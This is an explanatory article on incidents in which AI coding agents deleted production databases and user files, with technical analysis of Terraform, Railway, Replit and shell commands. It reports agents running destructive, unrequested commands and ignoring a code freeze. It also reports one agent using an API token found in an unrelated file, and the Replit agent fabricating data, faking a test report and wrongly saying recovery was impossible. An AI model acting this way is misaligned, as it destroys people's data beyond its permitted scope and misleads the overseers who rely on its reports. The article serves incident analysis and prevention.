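These rows follow from HashiCorp's rules, and nobody tested every combination. If they are right, the agent's proposal to run `destroy` would have been sound an hour earlier. With the archived state file in place, the command would have deleted infrastructure that should have been kept and left any remaining duplicates running.

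*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a study of how databases respond to agents' errors, describes the state file as stale. The file was older than the one it replaced, but it described production accurately, which is why Terraform could find the database and delete it. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, a report for Fortune, traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was real. The missing file explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because Terraform could not have destroyed a database that it had no record of. It could do so only with the correct file, which Grigorev had fetched as part of the repair.

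When the command completed, Grigorev still believed that it had removed only the duplicates. In the earlier cases, a command had done something other than what the agent supposed, and a better report of the result might have helped. Here Terraform accurately reported success, since it had deleted everything on its list, but the list covered the whole platform rather than only the duplicates. Because Terraform deleted the resources in the proper order, it did not hit an error that might have stopped it before it reached the database.

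It would have been easy to check what the command would delete before running it. `terraform plan -destroy` prints the list without deleting anything, and `terraform destroy` normally prints it and waits for the user to type "yes". The list would have included the course database, so it would have been hard to mistake for a list of duplicates. A guide by Firefly, a company that sells cloud-management software, reproduces the `terraform destroy` prompt, including the words "There is no undo", under a sample plan that lists a database among the resources to be removed. Grigorev's timeline, however, refers to an "auto-approve" command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, that option skips the approval even for deletions, and HashiCorp advises people who automate it to review a plan first. The agent could also have used the `-target` option to delete only specific resources.

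Grigorev noticed the problem when the course website would not load. The AWS console, where customers manage their resources, showed that the database, private network, load balancers and servers were gone. When he asked the agent where the database was, it told him, correctly this time, that the database had been deleted.

### Why the snapshots disappeared too

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries for every course on the platform. Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a snapshot every night at 2 am, but the console listed none. The event log showed that AWS had made that morning's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry.

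AWS's reference page for the deletion request, *DeleteDBInstance*, says that AWS by default deletes a database's automated backups along with the database. AWS keeps manual snapshots, and it also takes and keeps a final snapshot unless the request disables it. Support staff told Grigorev that the request was to delete everything, so AWS presumably took no final snapshot.

Someone deleting a database in the AWS console would have had more chances to stop. *Deleting a DB instance* describes a form that offers to take a final snapshot and keep the automated backups, and requires the user to type "delete me". Databases created in the console also have deletion protection on by default, and AWS refuses to delete them until someone turns it off. Grigorev had created his through Terraform, and the protection must have been off.

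He said in the interview that he had not known deleting the database would also delete its backups. AWS's own pages are inconsistent about this. One AWS help article says automated backups remain for the configured retention period after a deletion, but that is true only if the deletion request specifies keeping them.

Around midnight, Grigorev opened a support ticket. To get a faster answer, he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console. After a phone call, they escalated the case internally, and Grigorev rebuilt the rest of the platform with Terraform while he waited. The snapshot appeared in his account about 24 hours after the deletion. He created a new database from it and counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers.

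He wrote that AWS had restored everything. If the snapshot was the one from 2 am, up to 21 hours of submissions could be missing, but he mentions no gap. He could not have counted on the recovery. The reference page for the request describes the deleted backups as unrecoverable, while the longer guide advises customers to contact support immediately because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* groups the case with agents' deletions of production databases at Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026, and notes that in each case the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

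### What Grigorev changed

He started on the safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS:

- **State:** He moved the state file to S3, so that a new laptop finds the existing infrastructure. He later also gave the new site its own Terraform project, as the agent had recommended at the start.
- **Deletion:** He turned on protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS.
- **Backups:** He added copies in S3 that depend on neither the database nor Terraform, and he keeps earlier versions of those files. Each night an automated job also builds a fresh database from the latest backup, runs a simple count on it and then stops it, so that he knows the backup works.
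- **Commands:** The agent may no longer run Terraform. Grigorev reviews every plan and types the commands himself.

Remote state would have prevented the first mistake, since the plan would have listed five or six resources. It doesn't prevent the last mistake by itself, and it arguably makes `terraform destroy` more dangerous, because every computer with access now has the list of production resources. The separate project and the protection settings have to protect against that risk.

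Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource, including one from `terraform destroy`, so it would have stopped the command that night. It also prevents a less obvious loss from `apply`, which by default destroys a resource and creates a new one when a change can't be made to the live resource. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes a case in which an agent adding passwordless login repeatedly edited the settings of a user pool, the AWS resource that stores an application's accounts. The developer wrote that the changes had destroyed existing user data and that a later plan would have deleted the pool again.

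`prevent_destroy`, though, works only while the resource's entry is in the configuration, so an agent that removes the entry and runs `apply` deletes the resource anyway. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply* recommends a rule in an outside system as the only sure protection. AWS's deletion protection is one such rule, but Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can still switch it off from the command line.

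He therefore thinks an agent should have no access to production at all. His own setup doesn't go that far. He kept everything in one AWS account because he works alone and did not want the extra upkeep.

### Whose mistake it was

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had treated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as tasks to delegate, which removed the last safety layer, and he had relied on backups without testing a full restore. In the interview he declined to blame Claude because he had seen the command and not stopped it. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when Fortune published its report.

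Some readers were harsher. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes Varunram Ganesh, the founder of Lapis, who said Grigorev had told Claude to destroy his infrastructure and then complained when it did. Grigorev, however, says that the agent proposed the command and that he had earlier told it to leave production alone.

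Grigorev's own verdict may be a little too generous to the agent. He said that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows what that does. The agent did both, and the unpacking was a step in its own session. Grigorev had missed that step and thought he was agreeing to the removal of some duplicates.

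## Replit, 2025, and PocketOS, 2026: production databases deleted after an error

Grigorev saw the command that deleted his database before it ran, but the users in the next two cases learned of the deletion afterwards. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps, deleted a live database although the user had forbidden any changes. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company, while working on the company's test system. Both users had reason to think for a time that their data were permanently lost, but both got them back.

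### Nine days on Replit

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. He blogged about his experience with Replit on 12 July 2025, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He was building a front end for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog, reports that he did all of it on Replit, using its database and agent. By the eighth day he had complained of overwritten code and made-up data, but Tom's Hardware described him as still positive overall because he liked the agent's ideas and writing.

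He then declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked at empty query results (Fortune, 2025).

The freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still write to the database, so the freeze depended on the model following it.

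The agent itself said it "panicked", but an agent's later account of its motives is weak evidence. Lemkin had also supplied most of the confession by asking whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent's remark about empty queries is more useful because it refers to output the agent received, which someone with the log could check.

### What an empty result can mean

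A database query asks for the rows that meet some condition. If no row does, the query has still succeeded. Postgres, a widely used database program, prints "(0 rows)" and reports no error. It does report an error if the table itself is missing, so an empty result shows that the table exists and that this query, over this connection, found nothing in it. An agent can easily take that to mean that the data have disappeared, but there are several other explanations, and a further read can test each of them:

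| Why the query returned nothing | Are the data intact? | A check that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The condition matches no rows, for example because of a misspelt status | Yes | Count the rows without the condition |
| The connection leads to another database, such as an empty one for tests | Yes | Print the server and database name |
| The database hides rows that this user may not see | Yes | Repeat the count as the table's owner |
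| The app's code caught an error and returned an empty list instead | Usually | Run the query directly in the database |
| Somebody has deleted the rows | No | Repeat the count in the right database, then look for a backup |

None of these explanations justifies an immediate write. Even if the rows are gone, the first step is to find out which copies exist, because a new write can make recovery harder.

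The queries may also have come after the loss, since the only evidence that the empty results came first is the agent's own account. If an earlier command had already emptied the tables, the results were accurate, and whatever the agent did next was an attempt to repair damage it had caused.

### What the database command probably did

Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment* quotes an exchange in which the agent referred only to "database commands". The most obvious candidates are statements in SQL, the language of most databases. `DELETE` without a condition removes every row of a table, `TRUNCATE` does the same faster, and `DROP TABLE` removes the table as well. Once the database has committed such a change, SQL has no command to reverse it, and the rows can be restored only from a copy.

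Another candidate in a web app of this kind is a schema push. The push command compares the table descriptions in the app's code with the real database and changes the database to match the code. Suppose the database has a table `contacts` with 1,000 rows, and the agent has renamed it `people` in the code. A push tool may treat this as one table removed and another added, so it drops `contacts`, creates an empty `people` and reports success. Such tools generally warn before a change that would lose data, but they also have an option to proceed anyway. In Prisma, a common database toolkit, this option is `--accept-data-loss`.

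A schema push would be a reasonable response to an empty database, because it would create the missing tables and there would be no rows to lose. Like `terraform destroy`, it is harmless or destructive depending on what exists when it runs, and the agent had apparently taken a few empty results as evidence that the database was empty.

### Invented records

The agent probably began fabricating data before it deleted the database, because Lemkin was already complaining about made-up data by the eighth day, before he discovered the deletion. SFist (2025) instead reported that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. Audience Intelligence quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent had been "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data", along with fake reports and a false account of a unit test (an automatic check of a small piece of code). On a podcast, he said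 that none of the 4,000 people in one database existed.

Lemkin concluded that the agent had lied on purpose, but at least some of the fake records may have a more ordinary explanation. Developers routinely fill an empty table with sample rows to check that a page displays properly. A model trained on a lot of such code may do the same when a query returns no results, and in a live database the sample rows would be mixed with real ones. This doesn't excuse the false test report, which misled Lemkin regardless of its cause.

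Invented rows also hide a data loss from the simplest check, which is counting the rows. In the earlier shop example, counting the orders would have exposed the empty template. If the agent had filled the template with a few thousand plausible orders, the count would have looked normal, and the owner would have had to look up an order he knew to be real to discover the loss.

### The rollback that the agent ruled out

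The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack observed that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses "any database changes". Replit was able to recover the data, according to the article on the Alicante blog.

This was the most dangerous thing the agent did after the deletion. Someone who believes the old data are gone will start building a replacement, and a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint. After a day of rebuilding, getting the old database back would mean losing a day's work. After a month, the choice might be difficult, if the checkpoint still existed. Replit's rollback also reverts the conversation with the agent, so a user who wants to know what went wrong should save that conversation first.

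Within days of this, Gemini CLI wrongly reported that Gupta's files were lost. Lemkin could have checked his own agent's claim in a few minutes by reading Replit's documentation or asking its support staff.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". SFist reported that Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

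### PocketOS: a real fault and the wrong repair

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and his databases ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before release. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It found an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to Railway, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds.

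The agent had noticed a real failure. Crane doesn't say which credentials failed to match, but one common mismatch involves the database password. The standard packaged version of Postgres stores its password when it first sets up an empty data folder and ignores later changes to the setting. If somebody then changes the password in the app's settings, it no longer matches the one in the database. Deleting the data and letting Postgres start afresh fixes the mismatch, and some developers would do that on a staging database with nothing of value in it. The SQL command `ALTER USER` also fixes it, by setting a new password, and keeps the data.

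If the mismatch was of this kind, two repairs would have worked, and the agent chose the destructive one. It then applied that repair to the wrong database.

### A disk with an ID and no environment

Services on a platform like Railway run in containers, which lose their local files whenever the platform replaces them. Data that has to last goes on a volume, a disk that the platform attaches to the container at a fixed path. A database keeps its files there, so deleting the volume deletes the whole database. The deletion doesn't go through the database program, so the program can't block it.

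The agent deleted the volume with one web request containing `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. That line includes neither the word "production" nor the database's name, so a person reading it before it ran would have had to look up the ID to know what it referred to.

Ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguished a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in a particular environment such as staging or production. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the ID. Railway describes the deleted disk as a production volume, but neither company has explained whether staging and production shared it or the agent picked the wrong ID. In either case, the obvious first step would have been to run the read-only requests, documented on the same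 page, that list a project's volumes and show the details of each instance.

### What the token could do

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains with Railway's command-line program. He writes that nothing warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He also writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything.

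That last claim goes too far. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from August 2025, already described tokens that reached only one team's resources. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply to Crane, Abdelwahab lists narrower types of token and says that Crane's had the widest scope available. But Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

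Railway's *Public API* sets out how far each type reaches. The last column is an inference from those limits:

| Token | Where it works | Could it delete a production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project, created for staging | The staging environment of one project | It should not |
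| Project, created for production | The production environment of one project | Probably |

As the last row shows, Crane has a point. Railway's dashboard tokens differ in where they work, but none of them limits the kind of operation. Managing a live site's domains requires a token that works in production, and that token can probably delete the site's disk as well. A solution in the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* confirms that the company still had no read-only tokens in August 2026. It suggests telling the agent to ask for permission, the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS.

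In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on the same forum, a customer replied to sungkhum that users would be fine as long as they kept production keys out of random files. This is good advice, but Crane would not have known it applied to him, because he thought the key he had stored was for managing domains.

### Deletion without confirmation

Customers had 48 hours to restore volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the call was to a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Railway's public documentation told customers how to delete a volume through the API and warned that the deletion was permanent.

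Railway also knew this could happen. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer asked for help on its forum in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). The customer's Postgres service had two volumes attached at the same path and would not start, so the customer used `volumeDelete` to delete one, which turned out to hold the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API had deleted the volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

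The post is in the first person and doesn't mention an agent. If a person deleted the volume by hand, the case is a useful comparison because the mistake is nearly the same as the one at PocketOS. There was a real fault and deleting a volume was a plausible fix, but the ID belonged to the wrong volume. Deleting it through the dashboard would have left either of them two days to notice the mistake.

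Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by email or text message. If the API had only required the word DELETE in an extra field, an agent already confident that the volume belonged to staging would probably have filled it in. A confirmation that named the environment might have been more effective, since it would have contradicted the agent's guess.

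In *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, Railway announced that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and gave the incident as the reason.

Because of the delay, a successful deletion can now look like a failure. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, deleted some unused volumes, saw them still listed, concluded that the command had failed and ran it repeatedly. Every attempt had succeeded, but the success message didn't mention the waiting period, so meirelon suggested adding "retained for 48h" to it. The repeated commands did no harm, but an agent that drew the same conclusion might look for a stronger way to delete the volumes.

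The API's replies can also make a failed request look successful. According to Railway's API guide, a request refused because the sender lacks permission still returns HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, and the refusal appears only in a list of errors in the reply. `curl`, the program the agent used to send its request, normally exits with code zero as well, so an agent has to read the text of the reply to know whether the request succeeded.

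### Backups on the deleted disk

Crane's backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume. Railway's *Backups* lists this among its caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The page also describes the backups as copy-on-write, which means that a backup shares unchanged data with the live volume and needs extra space only for data that have changed since it was made. This makes backups quick and saves storage. It works well for restoring yesterday's version of a database after somebody runs a bad command inside it, but gives much less protection against the loss of the disk itself. Crane complained that a copy in the same place as the original is a snapshot and shouldn't be sold as a backup.

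He found one recoverable backup, which was three months old, and restored it. The database was then missing every reservation and new customer since January.

But Railway had other copies. Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failures, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. He also says the deletion had cascaded to the records of Crane's own backups, which made those backups look unavailable in the dashboard. This suggests some of them still existed when Crane thought they were gone. Abdelwahab doesn't say outright which copy Railway used for the recovery.

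Crane was still right to call the design unsafe. He had no access to the offsite copies and, as far as his post shows, didn't know about them. The Railway employee who answered antjanlaban didn't mention them either, although that customer had asked specifically for any snapshot from Railway's infrastructure. Customers can't rely on a copy that the provider may not look for. Since the incident, Railway has also delayed the deletion of backups.

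Restoring a backup can itself be a destructive fix. In August 2026, Railway warned in its guide to Postgres backups that restoring one removes any newer ones, but according to its general page on backups, the newer ones stay on the previous volume. Customers would be wise to find out which applies before restoring an old backup.

### The date, the outage and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane published his post on Saturday, 25 April, and wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page give the same date. Leib's report implies Saturday, apparently because Leib counted from the date of the post.

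Many reports mention 30 hours, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls this a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote in his post that 30 hours had passed since the deletion and Railway still had not given him an answer about recovery. By then he had restored the old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their data. He does not say how long the software was unavailable, but it must have been less than 30 hours.

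Because of gaps in the restored database, rental companies had no record of people who arrived to pick up cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but were still paying, because their billing records were with the payment company Stripe.

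Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, according to Leib. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's announcement with Monday's date, most likely because of a time difference. The data were therefore missing for a little over two days. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Weekend reports describing three months of data as lost were accurate when published but are now out of date.

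Cooper and Crane both said publicly that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Most of the two days was spent trying to reach someone who could do it. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but his post is inconsistent about Cooper's response. He quotes Cooper replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

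### Crane, the agent, Railway and Cursor

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action without being asked, and "violated every principle" it had been given. Crane treats this reply as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record". The log could confirm the unrequested deletion and the missing check, but the main evidence that the agent guessed about staging is its own statement.

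In its reply, the agent also cites a rule against running destructive commands that the user has not requested. The rule, as the agent quotes it, concerns commands in Git, the version-control program, such as a forced push. Deleting a cloud disk clearly violates the spirit of the rule, but a model that read the rule literally would not have seen it as covering this case. Crane says the wording matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules.

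He blames both Cursor and Railway. He writes that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy a production environment, but that none of them stopped this one. He also lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including a bug that the company acknowledged in December 2025 after an agent kept running commands when a user had told it not to run anything. He faults Railway for the token, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups.

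Railway conceded a good deal of this by changing the API, but its statements blamed the agent first. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but the agent took the token from a file, and Crane had created it for another purpose. Abdelwahab's description is more accurate. He writes that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, and that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse.

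Cursor's account of the incident is missing. ABC News asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery. Leib's article wrongly describes Cursor as a Railway product and credits Cursor with Railway's new guardrails. The two companies are separate, and Railway made all the changes.

Abdelwahab recommends that customers use Railway's own agent, which holds destructive operations for the user to review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, after which it deleted Postgres and its disk and set up an empty replacement. Nobody has verified the report, and it may predate some of the safeguards.

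### How the two deletions compare

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | Queries that returned nothing, by its own account | A credential mismatch in staging |
| What it assumed | Apparently, that something was wrong with the database | By its own account, that the deletion would affect only staging |
| How it reached the live data | It was working with the live database | It found a token for the whole account |
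| What it deleted | Data inside the database | The disk that held the database |
| What the user heard about recovery | The agent said it was impossible | Railway had no answer for more than 30 hours |

Clearer results would have helped the Replit agent more than the PocketOS agent. If the Replit agent's query had returned the database name and total row count along with the empty list, the agent might have had no reason to act. The PocketOS agent had read its error correctly, and a more detailed message about the credentials would not have told it who owned the volume its repair targeted. It had no reason to check ownership as long as it was sure of its guess.

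In both cases, the agent's access determined how much it could destroy. Lemkin's agent was developing the app against the database that held the live data, so any mistake it made could affect that data. With a separate development database, the incident would have been minor. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but this didn't protect production because the agent held a token that worked in both.

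The two kinds of deletion also need different backups. Another Railway customer removed production tables with `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, an SQL command that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them, and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply in that thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that these were "two very different scenarios". Railway keeps a snapshot for when a volume is deleted, but dropping tables inside the database leaves the volume in place. The 48-hour delay wouldn't help for the same reason. If Lemkin's agent had run its commands on a Railway database, these safeguards probably wouldn't have helped.

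Railway's volume backups would cover that case if the customer had scheduled them and the disk survived. The company now also offers point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which continuously copies the database's log of changes to separate storage and can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in the period covered, such as the minute before a bad SQL command. Because the log is not on the volume, it should also survive the deletion of the disk, but the customer has to turn on the feature beforehand.

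## Cleanup commands that deleted outside their folder

Grigorev, Lemkin and Crane recovered their data because a hosting company still had a copy. Agents have also deleted files from personal computers, usually while removing a single folder, and those files often have no backup. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds while removing an old test environment. Other users have lost a home directory or most of a drive.

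### The test copy with 614 junctions

The developer, whom the agent called Craig, had software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he gave the agent eleven repair jobs and told it to make and test the repairs on copies of the files and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

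The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, according to Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*. A junction looks like a folder in Windows but only holds the path of another folder, so a program that opens it gets the other folder's contents. Craig's junctions pointed to his live files.

The agent wrote a Python script to remove the old mirror. The script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 were in the mirror and 48,218 were live. The agent noticed the damage itself and told Craig to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

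It is unclear whether a failed command prompted this cleanup. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the project's script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a separate script to clear it. The agent may have run `build_mirror.py` and seen an error, or it may have read the code and found no function for refreshing in place. Either way, the files were lost because the agent wrongly assumed that everything listed under the mirror belonged to the mirror.

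### Why the script went through the junctions

According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent tried to prevent this by having its script go through the folders with Python's `os.walk` set not to follow links. That setting applies only to symbolic links. A junction is similar, but it can point only to a folder on the same machine, not to a file or another computer. Python's `os.path.islink()` returns false for a junction, so `os.walk` treats it as an ordinary folder and goes in.

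The script's guard worked only at the root of each junction. For example, if `mirror\data` is a junction to `live\data`, which has a subfolder `2024`, the guard detects the junction at `mirror\data` and the script skips the files directly inside it. But `mirror\data\2024` is an ordinary folder, so the guard doesn't flag it and the script deletes the live files there.

This may also explain the odd damage to Craig's Git repository. The script deleted the subfolders `objects`, `refs` and `logs` inside `.git`, and with them the stored file contents and the history. The index, a list of 7,221 file paths, survived, so Git could still list the files but could not restore them. The index is a single file at the top level of `.git`, so its survival is consistent with the mirror having a junction to `.git` and the guard sparing only the top level, though this is an inference.

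Deletion commands differ in what they do when they meet a link:

| Deletion | What happens |
|---|---|
| `rm -r folder` on Linux or macOS, with a symbolic link inside | Removes the link and leaves its target |
| `rm -r folder/link/*` on Linux or macOS | Deletes the target's contents, because the shell looks up the names through the link |
| `rmdir /s folder` in the Command Prompt, with a junction inside | Removes the junction and leaves its target |
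| `del folder\link` in the Command Prompt, where `link` is a junction | Deletes the files in the target |
| `Remove-Item -Recurse` in PowerShell | Depends on the version; some older ones emptied the target |
| Python's `shutil.rmtree`, since version 3.8 | Removes the junction and leaves its target |
| A Python loop that relies on `os.path.islink()` | Goes through junctions |

One call to `shutil.rmtree` would therefore have been safer than the script that the agent wrote with links in mind.

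Experience with `rm` on Linux is not a reliable guide to how it behaves on Windows, where `rm` comes from add-on software and its treatment of junctions can vary. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists a report in Claude Code's public bug tracker of an `rm -rf` that followed junctions and deleted the whole `C:\Users` directory. This is weak evidence, because yurukusa promotes protective tools for Claude Code and gives the case only a few lines.

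Craig's account is a single user's post, since deleted, and no one has independently examined his machine. It is still fairly credible, because the file counts add up exactly and Python's failure to detect junctions is easy to reproduce. Most of the Reddit replies blamed him for keeping no remote copy of the project. A remote copy would have made recovery much easier, though he had told the agent to leave the live files alone.

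### A folder named `~`

A path can also change its meaning before the deletion command starts. In Bash and similar shells, an unquoted tilde at the start of a word stands for the user's home directory, which holds their documents, settings and passwords. The shell replaces the tilde with the full path and then runs the command, so `rm` never sees the tilde. Wildcards and variables work the same way. For a user whose home directory is `/home/anna`, and whose current folder happens to contain a folder named `~`, the results are:

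| Command | What `rm` receives | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | `/home/anna` | The home directory |
| `rm -rf "~"` | `~` | The folder named `~` |
| `rm -rf ./~` | `./~` | The folder named `~` |
| `rm -rf *` | Every visible name in the current folder, including `~` | Those files and folders |
| `rm -rf "$dir"/*`, where `dir` is empty | `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc` and so on | Everything on the system that the user is allowed to delete |

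The option `-r` makes `rm` delete folders with everything in them, and `-f` suppresses its questions.

A folder named `~` is almost always a mistake. It usually appears when somebody puts the tilde in quotation marks, as in `mkdir -p "~/cache"`, or passes the path to a program that doesn't expand it. The folder is harmless, but the obvious command for removing it, `rm -rf ~`, deletes the home directory.

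Claude Code created a directory named `~` by mistake, later tried to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`, and deleted the user's home directory, according to issue 12637 in its bug tracker, dated 28 November 2025. Docker, which sells isolated environments for running agents, also describes the case in a blog post. Of the home-directory deletions, this one best fits the pattern of a destructive fix, because all the damage came from the agent's attempt to fix a harmless mistake.

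The two published summaries give different versions of the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on file systems for agents, includes an asterisk. An asterisk alone would have matched the folder named `~`, but Bash does not expand a tilde that comes from a wildcard, so the home directory would have survived unless it was the current folder. Docker's version explains the loss better, as would `~/*`. Both sources report that the agent had created the `~` folder itself.

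The best-known case of this kind came ten days later. A Reddit user, LovesWorkin, had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* is a copy of the post. The command was:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

Willison (2025) quotes Claude's statement that it found this line in the user's log, so the command itself is reasonably certain. Nobody knows why the last item was there. Docker suggests, among other guesses, that the agent included it to clean up the home directory too or was imitating examples from its training data.

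A simpler possibility is that the repository contained a folder named `~` and the agent copied its name from a listing. The first three items are folders in the repository, each with a trailing slash, which is how `ls -F` prints folders. It would have printed a folder named `~` as `~/`, and copying the listed names would have produced this command. The post doesn't mention such a folder, so this is a guess.

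Cursor may have made the same mistake on a Mac. *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session* reports that the agent ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la` while helping with a fault in a web demo. The second command lists the current folder, which makes sense as a follow-up if the agent mistook `~` for something inside that folder, but very little sense if it meant to delete the home directory. macOS blocked some of the deletions.

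### Wildcards, variables and a missing command

In the earlier of the two Claude Code issues, number 10077, Mike Wolak reported on 21 October 2025 that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root of his Ubuntu system, which ran inside Windows. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, and every file he owned was gone. Docker adds that he had not switched off permission requests, and blames Claude Code for not detecting how the command would expand.

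That goes further than the evidence, because *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that the log did not record the exact command. The error messages give a clue to what it was. By default, GNU's `rm` does not delete `/` itself, but it does not block `/*`, which the shell expands into a list of the top-level folders. `/*` often results from a wildcard after an empty variable, as in the last row of the table. It is unknown whether Wolak's agent was cleaning up after a failure.

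A variable can also hold a valid path that is the wrong one to delete. In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clear out the temporary folders that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested whether the script would refuse dangerous targets, including his home directory. The test correctly flagged the home directory, but the test's cleanup step then reused the same variable, which still held that path, and deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped it too late, but recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other traces.

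A switch to an older model partway through the session may have contributed, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but the article's only evidence is the newer model's better coding results. The test only had to check whether the script accepted or rejected a path, so it did not need a real home directory.

A delete command with the correct path can still destroy needed files if the folder's contents have changed. yurukusa lists an April 2026 report in which Claude Code moved files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder, losing 1,500 files.

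### Antigravity and the root of the C: drive

On Windows, similar mistakes have often reached the root of a drive. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, described one in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum. The user had been downloading scientific journals in bulk. After a minor download error, the user reported telling the agent on 21 July 2026 to stop, delete that session's working folders and start again. The agent deleted most of what it could on the C: drive.

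A failed step did come first here, but the agent did not misread it. The user ordered the deletion, and the mistake was in carrying it out. The thread contains several explanations:

- **A bare backslash.** The agent, after reading its log, said it had run `rmdir /s /q \`. In the Command Prompt, a backslash on its own means the root of the current drive, `/s` includes everything below it and `/q` skips the confirmation. This would account for the damage, and the agent had the log to read from. The user published the agent's statement but not the log.
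- **Lost context.** The user suspected that the agent had ignored earlier instructions limiting it to the journal folders. Nothing in the thread supports this, and a damaged path would have had the same result even if the agent remembered them perfectly.
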